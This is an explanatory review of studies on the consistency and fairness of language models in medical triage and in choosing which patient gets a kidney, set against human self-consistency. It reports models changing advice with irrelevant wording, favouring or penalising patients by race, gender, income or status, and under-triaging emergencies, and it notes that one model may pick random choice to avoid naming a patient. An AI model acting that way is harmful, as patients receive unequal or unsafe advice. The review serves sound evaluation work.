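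A model's average score can also hide large swings on single cases. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* gives GPT-5.1 an average of 12.9 out of 15, in the middle of the models it compares, but the model's score on one case varied by 11 points over three runs.

### Doctors asked twice

Doctors don't always repeat their own judgments either. In *Noise* (2016), Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists rated the severity of biopsy results twice, and the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.61. This correlation can't be compared directly with a flip rate between two treatments.

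Franc and colleagues' casualties allow a rough comparison on the same cases. Two specialists in disaster medicine, working separately, chose the same colour for 88.2% of the patients. Neither did the exercise twice, but we can still estimate how often they would have agreed with themselves. Suppose there are two possible colours for a patient, and the first doctor picks red with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. If their answers vary independently, then

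$$\text{average agreement with self} = \text{agreement with each other} + (p-q)^2$$

The last term can't be negative, and the same holds with four colours. So the two doctors should, on average, have agreed with themselves at least as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests a self-agreement rate of about 88% or more.

Based on the published figures, the chance that two GPT-4 answers to the same prompt matched was between 70% and 90%. GPT-4 probably repeated its answers less often than the specialists did, but the ranges overlap. The doctors also had written cases and a flowchart to follow, which should make it easier for them to be consistent. A fairer test would give doctors and chatbots the same difficult decisions, such as Landon and colleagues' four, and ask the doctors again after enough time for them to forget their first answers.

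## The same patient described in different words

Two people sent chatbots very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was told to lie down in a dark room, the other to seek emergency care. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report this as an extreme case in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

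Both people were study participants, among 1,298 UK adults asked to imagine themselves in everyday medical situations. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants said what they would do and which conditions they were considering. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group in late summer and autumn 2024.

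When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of answers and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in no more than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but named a relevant condition less often.

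The two haemorrhage messages received opposite advice, but this doesn't show that the wording caused the difference. The chatbot might also have given both answers if the same message had been sent twice, and two very similar messages can differ in a detail that matters to a doctor.

### Missing facts and changed wording

Much of the gap between the models alone and the people using them probably arose because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked.

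Information was also lost between the models' replies and the users' final answers. The replies included a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as the final answers did. Users had to choose from an average of 2.2 suggestions, only a third of which were right.

The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient, and ran ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations. In 26 combinations, the simulated patient chose the right action either every time or never. Real people varied much more, so a tester who relied on simulated patients would have missed most of the inconsistency.

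An incomplete account can justify a different answer. Suppose one man asks about heartburn without mentioning that the pain spreads to his left arm, and another with the same symptoms does mention it. A chatbot that suggests an antacid to the first man and sends the second to hospital is not contradicting itself, though it may be at fault for not asking the first man about other symptoms. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

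Testers therefore have to study missing information separately from rewording, by removing a fact and accepting that the best response may be a question. *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability* reports that models' accuracy fell most when physical examination findings or test results were missing, and that leaving out demographic details generally had a smaller effect.

*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, 2025) describes a case in which a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, though not urgently. When asked "Can the surgeon proceed with the surgery?", Gemini 1.5 answered yes, because the operation was in the girl's interest. When asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", it answered no, because her parents had to agree. The facts were the same, but the second question drew attention to a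 missing one, whether the parents had consented. A good adviser would have answered the first question by asking whether anyone had called the parents.

Mugu used this and other prompting techniques to bring three older models closer to the majority view of five doctors on 44 such cases. Gemini's answers matched the doctors' on 22 cases at first, no better than chance, and on 38 afterwards. ChatGPT's matches rose from 27 to 39. Mugu kept adjusting the prompts on the same 44 cases until agreement stopped improving, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

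### Spelling, tone and gender

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues kept the clinical facts the same and changed how patients wrote. They used about 200 messages, some from invented cancer patients and some from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. They tested four models, all now old: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med.

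The researchers changed the messages in nine ways. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, and made the language uncertain or "colourful" (more dramatic). They added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put the whole message in lower case or capitals. Several of these changes imitate the writing of people whom a chatbot might serve badly, such as anxious patients or those with limited English.

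The researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home and whether it advised a visit to a clinician. They also ran the original messages several times. The table shows how many percentage points more often the advice changed when a message was altered than when the original was repeated. The last column shows the rise in mistaken advice to manage at home, judged against doctors' answers.

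| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Advice on seeing a clinician changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
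| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The results for tone are open to the same objection as some of the retold disputes. A patient who sounds desperate may be in more pain, and one who sounds unsure may have milder symptoms, so a doctor could reasonably take tone into account. The objection doesn't apply to extra spaces or capital letters, which give no information about a patient's health. They still changed the advice about managing at home 5 to 6 points more often than repetition did.

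The rewrites produced more mistaken advice to stay at home, but Gourabathina and colleagues say overall accuracy on these messages didn't change. Corrections to other answers must have roughly offset the new mistakes.

Women fared worse in several ways. After most of the changes, the models' advice about seeing a clinician shifted more often for women than for men, and more often towards wrongly skipping the visit. In several versions, advice about managing at home was less stable for men, but women were still more likely to be told to manage at home when they needed a clinician. The researchers also removed all mention of gender and had each model predict it. Similar gaps appeared between the patients a model classified as women and those it classified as men, which suggests that removing a patient's sex from a record may not remove its influence on the advice.

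A small model, Llama 3 8B, wrote four of the nine kinds of altered message, including the two that changed the tone. It also sorted the answers. The researchers checked its work by hand but list its use as a limitation.

They then tried seven of the changes on more than 1,300 exam-style cases, some presented as conversations with a simulated patient. The models' diagnoses became about 7 points less accurate on average. The drop was between 5 and 9 points for every change and every format, so swapping a patient's gender reduced accuracy about as much as adding typing errors. Such uniform drops may partly come from something all the altered versions shared, rather than from the individual changes.

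### Social descriptions

Omar and colleagues varied the patient's background rather than the patient's writing. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the experiment, which was published in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers presented each of 1,000 emergency department cases with 32 different social and demographic backgrounds and kept the clinical details the same. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on how urgently to see each patient, which tests to order, what treatment to give and whether to assess the patient's mental health. The models judged each patient separately and did not have to choose between patients.

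The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and more often advised no further tests for those described as having a low income. They more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups than for other patients.

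More care is not always better. An unneeded invasive procedure carries risks, and an unneeded psychiatric assessment can distract from the physical complaint that brought someone to hospital. Some labels can be clinically relevant; a homeless patient, for example, may have nowhere to recover. But it's hard to see how a patient's income could affect whether a scan is medically necessary.

Telling the model to avoid bias may help somewhat. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that such prompting reduced the bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o.

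*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* (2026) applied Omar and colleagues' method to OpenEvidence, the chatbot that never changed its recommendation in Landon and colleagues' study, and found a partial improvement. Across 100 emergency cases with 20 social labels, OpenEvidence gave consistent advice on urgency, tests and treatment, but its advice on mental health varied with the label. It recommended mental health screening in 9% of responses when the case had no label, 22 to 24% for transgender patients, 47% for Black transgender women, and 78 to 87% for homeless patients.

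The difference may exist because doctors have clearer written rules for triage and treatment than for deciding when an emergency patient needs a mental health check. A model that can follow a rule can rely less on associations with a group of people.

The direction of the bias also varies. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, collected 2.04 million responses from 12 models on 100 invented cases of dizziness. The models were less likely to give some marginalised groups a mental health referral, the reverse of the earlier result. A hospital would therefore have to test its model on the kinds of patient it expects to see, because no single adjustment can correct for bias across every model and complaint.

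### When a relevant fact changes and the answer doesn't

A model that told everyone to see a doctor would score perfectly on all of these tests, so testers also have to change details that should affect the answer.

In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reworded familiar puzzles and ethical dilemmas. In one old riddle, a boy and his father have a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The researchers rewrote the riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, which left nothing to solve, but some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

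In a standard medical-ethics case, doctors must decide whether to overrule religious parents who refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. Researchers changed the case so that the parents had already consented. Many models still recommended overriding a refusal, according to a Mount Sinai press release quoted in Mind Matters News' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas*.

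Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models relied on patterns in their training data, where the usual version of each story appears many times. If so, the failure should be worst in cases that closely resemble a famous one, and an ordinary patient's history might cause less trouble. The researchers ran each question ten times on seven models, but they selected examples in which models struggled, so the results don't show how often models fail this way in practice. The models are also old, as the researchers posted an earlier version of the paper, *ChatGPT-o1 and the Pitfalls of Familiar Reasoning in Medical Ethics*, in September 2024.

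A model that always recommended overriding the parents would have looked consistent, and to many doctors correct, if it had been tested only on rewordings of the original transfusion dilemma. The version in which the parents consent shows that the model may not have been responding to the refusal.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began the test they describe in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They changed both relevant and irrelevant details of the cases. They wrote 30 scenarios in two forms, one with symptoms alone and one that also included objective findings such as laboratory results. Each of these 60 cases had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as a lack of insurance,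 and whether the patient passed on a misleading opinion. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

The misleading opinions, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", had a clear effect in borderline cases, where the advice shifted in 13.3% of answers with such a remark and 3.3% without one. According to the abstract, most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was narrow (21 of 40). Some of the remarks were false alarms, which would be expected to shift advice towards more urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable. The remarks had no significant effect in clear cases, as one would expect if a small influence matters mainly when the options are closely balanced.

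Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect either. This is more encouraging than Omar and colleagues' results, but the test was too small to rule out a problem. The chatbot recommended too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, and the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favor to 14 points against them.

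Adding objective findings raised accuracy in the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of that gain came from patients who could safely stay at home. In one scenario, a young man has had a sore throat for three days. When the message included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, the chatbot correctly advised him to stay at home in all 16 versions. Without the test result, it told him to see a doctor in 13 of 16. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted those 13 answers as errors because their doctors thought he could stay at home either way. But the chatbot explained that he needed a check for strep, which is reasonable advice for someone who hasn't had one.

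The findings didn't help with emergencies. One patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Given only his symptoms, the chatbot sent him to the emergency department in all 16 versions. When the message also included the blood results that confirmed the condition, it sent him there in only 11. Its answers identified the ketoacidosis but classed it as mild.

The other emergency was a worsening asthma attack. The chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 15 of 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, and in 13 of 16 when it also gave measurements showing that the patient was starting to have trouble breathing out carbon dioxide. The chatbot described this as an early warning sign but then gave reasons to discount it. Its advice was usually wrong and changed little with the patient's race, sex or circumstances.

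The result that drew the most attention, that the chatbot recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, came from these two patients. This is serious for the two conditions, but a poor estimate for emergencies in general. In an additional test on stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, the chatbot never recommended too little urgency in 128 answers.

Irrelevant information also stopped the chatbot from displaying a banner with a crisis line for a patient with suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which don't make a suicidal person any safer, it appeared in none. All 32 answers advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so a tester who compared only the level of urgency would have found the chatbot consistent.

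The researchers asked for one of four letters, which left no room for a question or for advice that depended on how the symptoms developed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that this format accounts for some of the errors. In its first experiment, with five leading models and 17 scenarios, the models did better when they answered patient-style messages in their own words than when they had to choose a letter. In a second experiment, which followed the original method more closely, free answers did slightly worse, and the best results came from patient-style messages combined with a forced choice. The format affects the score, but letting a model answer freely does not reliably improve it.

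Later in the year, Xiao and colleagues tested chatbots on a different set of emergencies and let them answer in their own words. ChatGPT-5.5 did much better than ChatGPT Health had, recommending too little urgency for 8% of the emergencies. Across all 150 questions, the respiratory specialists found major safety errors in 3.3% of its answers, compared with 6.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 10.0% for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT Health had run on a small version of GPT-5, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger model. However, the two tests shared no cases, and Xiao and colleagues worded each question only one way.

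## Choosing between two kidney patients: people and chatbots compared

People who choose between the same two kidney patients on different days sometimes change their answer, and how often they do is a useful benchmark for chatbots. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public who should get a single available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant, had waited five years, had one elderly dependent and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years and could work 40 hours a week, but had waited three years, had no elderly dependents and was obese. Participants chose the first patient in 52.9% of all answers and the second in 47.1%.

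Each session contained 60 pairs. In the second and larger of two studies, six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' sides and the order of the facts to make the repetition hard to notice. Three of the six had an obvious answer and three divided people. For each person and each repeated pair, they calculated

$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{answers that match the person's more frequent choice}}{\text{all the person's answers to that pair}}$$

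Someone who picks one patient 16 times and the other four times is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%.

Stability averaged 99.0% to 99.6% on the obvious pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the divisive ones. Only five of the 52 people in the analysis always gave the same answer when a pair was repeated. In the smaller study, with 19 people, stability on the pairs meant to be hard was higher, at 89.7% to 95.3%, but only one of those pairs really divided the participants.

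A person who is 90% stable will give two different answers about 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so a stability of 86% doesn't mean that two answers match 86% of the time. Judging from the published averages and their spread, two answers from the same person to a divisive pair differed roughly a fifth of the time. The chatbots that Landon and colleagues tested on four hard hospital cases had a flip rate of 25%, which is not much worse, but the comparison is rough because the decisions were different.

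Boerstler and colleagues also report that people agree with themselves from one session to the next only slightly more than they agree with each other. They fitted statistical models to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The predictions matched on 79.6% of pairs for the same person in different sessions, and on 73.4% for different people.

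This comparison probably understates how far people agree with themselves. Each same-person model used answers from only one session, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so had less estimation error. When the researchers simulated someone who applied a fixed rule perfectly, the models from separate sessions still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. The repeated pairs are clearer evidence. On the pair described above, two answers from the same person differed about a fifth of the time, while two answers from different people would differ about half the time.

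Most of the instability was in close calls. The researchers estimated how much each fact mattered to each person with the formula

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})} = \sum_j \beta_j\,(a_j - b_j)$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the two patients' values on fact $j$, such as years of life gained, and $\beta_j$ is the weight the person gives it. The right-hand side is the gap between the patients' priority scores. With no gap, the formula predicts a coin toss, and with a gap of 2 it predicts that the person will choose the higher-scoring patient 88% of the time. On the divisive pairs, people with smaller gaps were indeed less stable (a correlation of 0.54). Answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the pair described above, so haste is an unlikely explanation.

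### A change of mind or noise

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a similar amount of instability. It described each patient by eight facts and again repeated six pairs twice per session. The facts favoured one patient by seven to one in the easiest pairs and split four to four in the hardest. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when there were more trade-offs.

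These figures come from the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. The rest may well have been less consistent. All the participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions, and doctors or patients might answer differently.

Stability scores don't show whether someone has changed their mind. Suppose one person sees a pair ten times and answers AAAAABBBBB, while another answers ABBABAABAB. Both are 50% stable, but the first seems to have changed their mind halfway through, and the second seems undecided or not paying attention.

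Keswani and colleagues looked for lasting changes by fitting a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checking how well that person's models agreed, after correcting for chance. If all the variation were noise, models from sessions a week apart would agree as well as those from sessions two days apart. Agreement fell slightly as the gap grew (a correlation of −0.12). Some people probably changed how they decided, but most of the instability doesn't look like a steady move from one view to another.

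Even a lasting change may not be an improvement. People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or grown tired and taken a shortcut. An AI system meant to follow their values should use the later answers in the first case and perhaps the earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't settle this from people's choices alone and also need to ask for their reasons.

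If a chatbot gets the same text in a series of new conversations and its answers differ, the reason can't be that it thought the matter over between runs.

### Fourteen choices, sixty times

Chatbots varied very little when researchers repeated a simpler set of kidney choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, all now old, on 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of people. The patients differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, or how many children depended on them. Nine pairs differed in only one of these ways, and five in more than one. Each model worked through all 14 pairs in a single conversation, with its earlier answers still in view, and the researchers repeated the whole conversation 60 times.

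On average, 17.31% of people chose the less popular patient in a pair. By comparison, each model went against its own majority choice in between 0.24% and 6.19% of its answers.

The human and model figures measure different things, so they don't show that the models were steadier than people. The human figure measures disagreement between people who each answered a pair once, while the model figure measures variation within one model. If 83 of 100 people would always choose patient A and the other 17 would always choose patient B, the human figure would be 17% even though nobody changed their mind. The right comparison for a model's variation is how often one person departs from their usual answer, which in Boerstler and colleagues' second study was at most 1% on obvious pairs and 12 to 14% on divisive ones.

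Dickerson and colleagues defend their comparison by arguing that an organisation would use one model for many cases, so it matters whether the model's answers reflect the range of views in the population. This is a reasonable point about representing the public, but not about consistency. They also gave each model Boerstler and colleagues' divisive pairs 30 times, which could have allowed a direct comparison with people's stability, but they report the results as averages across all the models, which hide how much any one model varied.

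The low variation also depended on keeping the conversation the same. The researchers tried asking each question in a new conversation, changing the order of the 14 questions, and describing patient B before patient A. For each model, the table shows the percentage of answers that went against its own majority choice, then the percentage of pairs in which its preferred patient changed. One pair out of 14 is 7%.

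| Model | Minority answers | New conversation each time | Questions reordered | Patient B described first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.19 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.02 | 29 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.98 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.40 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.19 | 36 | 14 | 36 |

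Gemini 2.0 Flash gave its usual answer 98% of the time, but its preference changed in 43% of pairs when the same questions came in a different order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its usual answer less often, but none of its preferences changed with the order. Nearly all the changes were in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependents. The models also disagreed with one another about dependents.

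The GPT-4o figure in the first column may be wrong, since the paper's detailed results imply about 0.1%. The summary leaves out the ninth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, for which the detailed results imply 6 to 7%. The last check would not detect a preference for the label "Patient A", because the patients seem to have kept their labels when their positions changed.

Removing the earlier questions had a larger effect in another experiment, where the models compared eight types of patient in all 28 possible pairs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put lighter drinkers ahead of younger patients when they could see the earlier questions and answers, but did the reverse when each pair came in a new conversation. Without the earlier questions, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whoever was labelled "Patient A" when the choice was between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same state of health.

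The researchers also report that changing the temperature reversed the models' choices on two of the 14 pairs, but it seems more likely that the patients in those pairs had swapped places in some runs. In one pair, GPT-4o chose the lighter drinker every time at a temperature of 1 and the heavier drinker every time at 0 and 2. Five other models show the same reversal, complete or nearly so, on the same two pairs. Raising and lowering the temperature have opposite effects, so it would be odd for both to reverse the choices completely.

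### Random choice as an answer

Dickerson and colleagues then added a third option, "Flip a coin". People chose it fairly often across all the pairs, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though still much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference.

Training four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people made them flip the coin more often but didn't teach them when to flip it. Afterwards, more than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models didn't flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

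*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a later experiment, found almost the opposite. It tested 12 newer models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, for 19 configurations in total. In its cases, patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs, which may have contributed to the kidney failure, and patient A never did. Patient B has stopped, is unlikely to relapse and has the same prospects as patient A. The options were to choose A, choose B or decide randomly.

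In an earlier survey that used the same cases, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to patient A, 3.2% gave it to patient B and the rest decided randomly. The models decided randomly in 82.6% of answers. In the seven models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the rate of random decisions from 81.5% to 88.0%. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, nearly always choosing patient A and never deciding randomly. GPT-5.4 mini was another, choosing patient B about a fifth of the time.

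Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to the facts of the cases. The patients in Dickerson and colleagues' cases differed in ways that many people consider relevant to who should get an organ, such as age, so the models had a basis for choosing. In the newer cases, the patients differed only in a past habit with no remaining medical effect. The models agreed that choosing on that basis would be unfair, with an average rating of 5.6 on a seven-point agreement scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

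The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The two studies have only one model in common, Llama 3.3 70B, so some of the difference could come from changes between model generations. Dickerson and colleagues also included pairs of patients who differed only in past drinking. The models usually chose the lighter drinker, perhaps because the prompt didn't state that the drinking had no effect on the patient's prospects. Giving both sets of cases to the same models would settle the question.

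The name of the random option made little difference. Hosseini and colleagues tried four names on five of the models. The models chose "decide randomly" in 79.3% of answers, "leave it to chance" in 77.8%, "flip a coin" in 73.5% and "decline to choose" in 59.1%. The researchers conclude that the models prefer to give both patients an equal chance. The lower figure for "decline to choose" supports that, but it is still a majority. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the random option every time, whatever its name, and may have done so only to avoid naming a patient.

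The other questions in the prompt made more difference. The original prompt also asked whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of patient B's habit, and each conversation covered many similar cases. When the researchers asked only who should get the kidney, in a new conversation each time, the share of answers in favour of choosing at random fell from 83% to 64%. Random choice was still the most common answer, as they point out, but the 19-point fall means that the verdict changed in at least 19% of answers on average, although the patients were the same.

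Some of the models' written reasoning supports the fairness explanation. The researchers collected reasoning or explanations from five configurations and found 279 answers in which the model rated patient B as highly responsible but still decided randomly. A keyword search found both an acknowledgement of that responsibility and an appeal to fairness in 97% of these answers. However, the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its answer, and the prompt for this test differed from the original one.

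### "Responsible" and "at fault"

Hosseini and colleagues also report that the models agreed with people about whether patient B was "responsible" but not about whether patient B was "at fault". In one set of cases, they asked whether patient B was responsible for not getting the kidney. The models averaged 3.37 on a five-point scale and people averaged 3.56. In the other set, they asked whether it was patient B's "own fault". The models averaged 2.90 on a seven-point scale and people averaged 4.84.

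The researchers treat this as an effect of the wording, but the cases also differed. In the first set, half of the patients had continued their habit after the diagnosis. In the second, all had stopped, and one third of the cases said that patient B had neither known of the risk nor had easy access to information about it. The models were very lenient in those cases, with an average fault rating of 1.45.

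A fairer comparison would include only the patients in the first set who had stopped and only those in the second who had known the risk. The models' averages are then 2.92 out of 5 for responsibility and 3.82 out of 7 for fault, both just below the neutral midpoint. Much of the apparent effect of the word "fault" on the models may therefore come from differences in the facts about the patients. Asking both questions about the same patient on the same scale would show how much of the effect comes from the word itself.

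### Random for kidneys but not for hips

Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning decided randomly in every kidney and lung-cancer case, but gave a hip replacement to the patient who had never smoked in 85% of answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning also favoured the non-smoker more often for hip replacements, in 73% of answers, up from 33%. Most models didn't change in this way, and the average difference between the three treatments could be due to chance.

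The change isn't necessarily an inconsistency. In the kidney cases, smoking may have contributed to the disease, but the prompt gave both patients the same prospects. In the hip cases, smoking hadn't caused the worn joint but made infection and slow healing after surgery more likely. A model could coherently avoid penalising past behaviour and still account for surgical risks. However, patient B had stopped smoking in the hip cases too, which should have reduced those risks and so weakens this defence.

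### What a random answer means for consistency

A model that answers "decide randomly" every time has a flip rate of zero, even though the kidney would go to different patients on different days. Testers should therefore count "decide randomly" as a separate verdict. Otherwise they might mistake a fixed policy of drawing lots for inconsistency or exclude it as a refusal.

A model that names patient A in half of its runs and patient B in the other half gives each patient the same chance, but it differs from an open lottery. Nobody has decided to choose by chance, and the patients don't know that they were chosen that way. The odds could also shift if someone rewords the question or lists the patients in a different order. With an open lottery, the hospital can choose the odds and show afterwards that it kept to them.

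Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who finds two patients equally deserving may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and still be following a stable strategy. But they note that the patients care who is chosen.

A hospital that accepted the answer "decide randomly" would also need to make the draw outside the chatbot, using a random-number generator or a coin. Dickerson and colleagues cite studies in which language models failed to choose randomly, for example in games of rock-paper-scissors.

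### The same candidates in another task

Real kidney allocation usually involves a list of candidates rather than a pair. In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) used records from the US transplant waiting list to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, all now old models. They listed 15 medically compatible candidates for each of 20 donated kidneys. The models had to pick the best candidate in the Choose-One task and rank all 15 in the Rank-All task. The researchers shuffled each list three times and ran each order five times, giving 300 answers per task.

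To summarise the rankings, they used Borda scores, a method from voting theory. With $m$ candidates, the one in position $k$ receives

$$\text{score} = m - k$$

so the first of 15 gets 14 points, the last gets none and the average is 7.

The two tasks could give different impressions of how a model treated the same people. In Claude's rankings, Hispanic candidates averaged 8.07 points, the highest of the four larger ethnic groups. But when Claude had to choose one person, it picked a Hispanic candidate in only 44 of 300 answers (15%), although they made up 20% of the candidates. White candidates scored below average in the rankings, with a mean of 6.30 points, but received 40% of the first choices, almost exactly their share of the list.

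These results don't strictly contradict each other. A candidate who came second every time would average 13 points and never come first, so a group can rank well on average and still receive few kidneys. The results would contradict each other if Claude ranked one person first but picked another from the same list. Murray and colleagues report only group totals, so readers can't check whether this happened.

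The paper describes a sharper reversal for Gemini. With blood type, height and weight removed from the records, Gemini ranked more Black candidates near the top but picked fewer of them as the single best candidate. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because first choices of Black candidates fell only from 83 to 76, and their average score in the rankings also fell, from 7.03 to 6.58.

The models also differed in how much their rankings varied between runs. With all the information available, a candidate's score typically varied by about three points for GPT-4o and by one to one and a half for Claude and Gemini. Removing blood type, height and weight reduced the variation for Claude and GPT-4o but roughly doubled it for Gemini. The runs used three different orders of candidates, so these figures include any effect of order as well as random variation.

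A candidate's ranking can be less stable when there are reasons both for and against giving them priority. One candidate had blood type AB and could accept a kidney from almost any donor, while candidates with other blood types had fewer options. All three models therefore tended to rank this candidate near the bottom. But the candidate had also waited 682 days, one of the three longest waits on the list, and their rank varied more than the other AB candidate's. Murray and colleagues suggest that the long wait counted for more in some runs and the blood type in others.

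Some of the models' answers varied even when a clear rule applied. A separate test asked the models whether a kidney suited a candidate. The researchers defined a suitable match as compatible blood types, a height difference under 12.5 cm and a weight difference under 15 kg. GPT-4o answered correctly 69% of the time when the prompt omitted these criteria and 88% when it included them. Adding four worked examples to the criteria reduced accuracy to 75%.

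## Two patients with equal medical need: the effect of position, status and added details

When two patients have the same medical need and would benefit equally, any choice between them must rest on something other than medical reasons. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) gave a GPT-5 chat model 30,618 such pairs and made it choose one patient from each. They ran the whole test on 8 October 2025.

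The seven scenarios covered services a hospital might have to ration: a complex-care team, home monitoring, intensive social work, an early specialist appointment, fast access to mental health care, a grant for rehabilitation equipment, and money from the hospital's foundation. The model was told that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. It had to pick Patient A or Patient B and give each a priority score from 0 to 100.

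The patients could differ in age, gender, race, appearance, occupation, connections to the hospital's leaders, public profile and donations. The researchers created a profile for each of the 8,748 combinations and shuffled the profiles into pairs for each scenario. The table shows how some characteristics affected a patient's chance of selection, averaged over both positions. The baseline is 50%, each patient's chance when both have the same description.

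| Characteristic | Compared with | Odds ratio | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 16.48 | +30.7 |
| Black | White | 8.07 | +16.3 |
| Asian | White | 4.83 | +12.8 |
| Non-binary | Man | 3.72 | +10.0 |
| Woman | Man | 2.35 | +6.8 |
| Dishevelled | Casually dressed | 1.93 | +3.8 |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service worker | 0.68 | −2.6 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 0.23 | −8.9 |
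| Large public following | Not publicly known | 0.15 | −16.1 |
| Major donor | Non-donor | 0.09 | −18.0 |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 0.12 | −19.4 |
| High-status job | Hourly or service worker | 0.06 | −19.5 |

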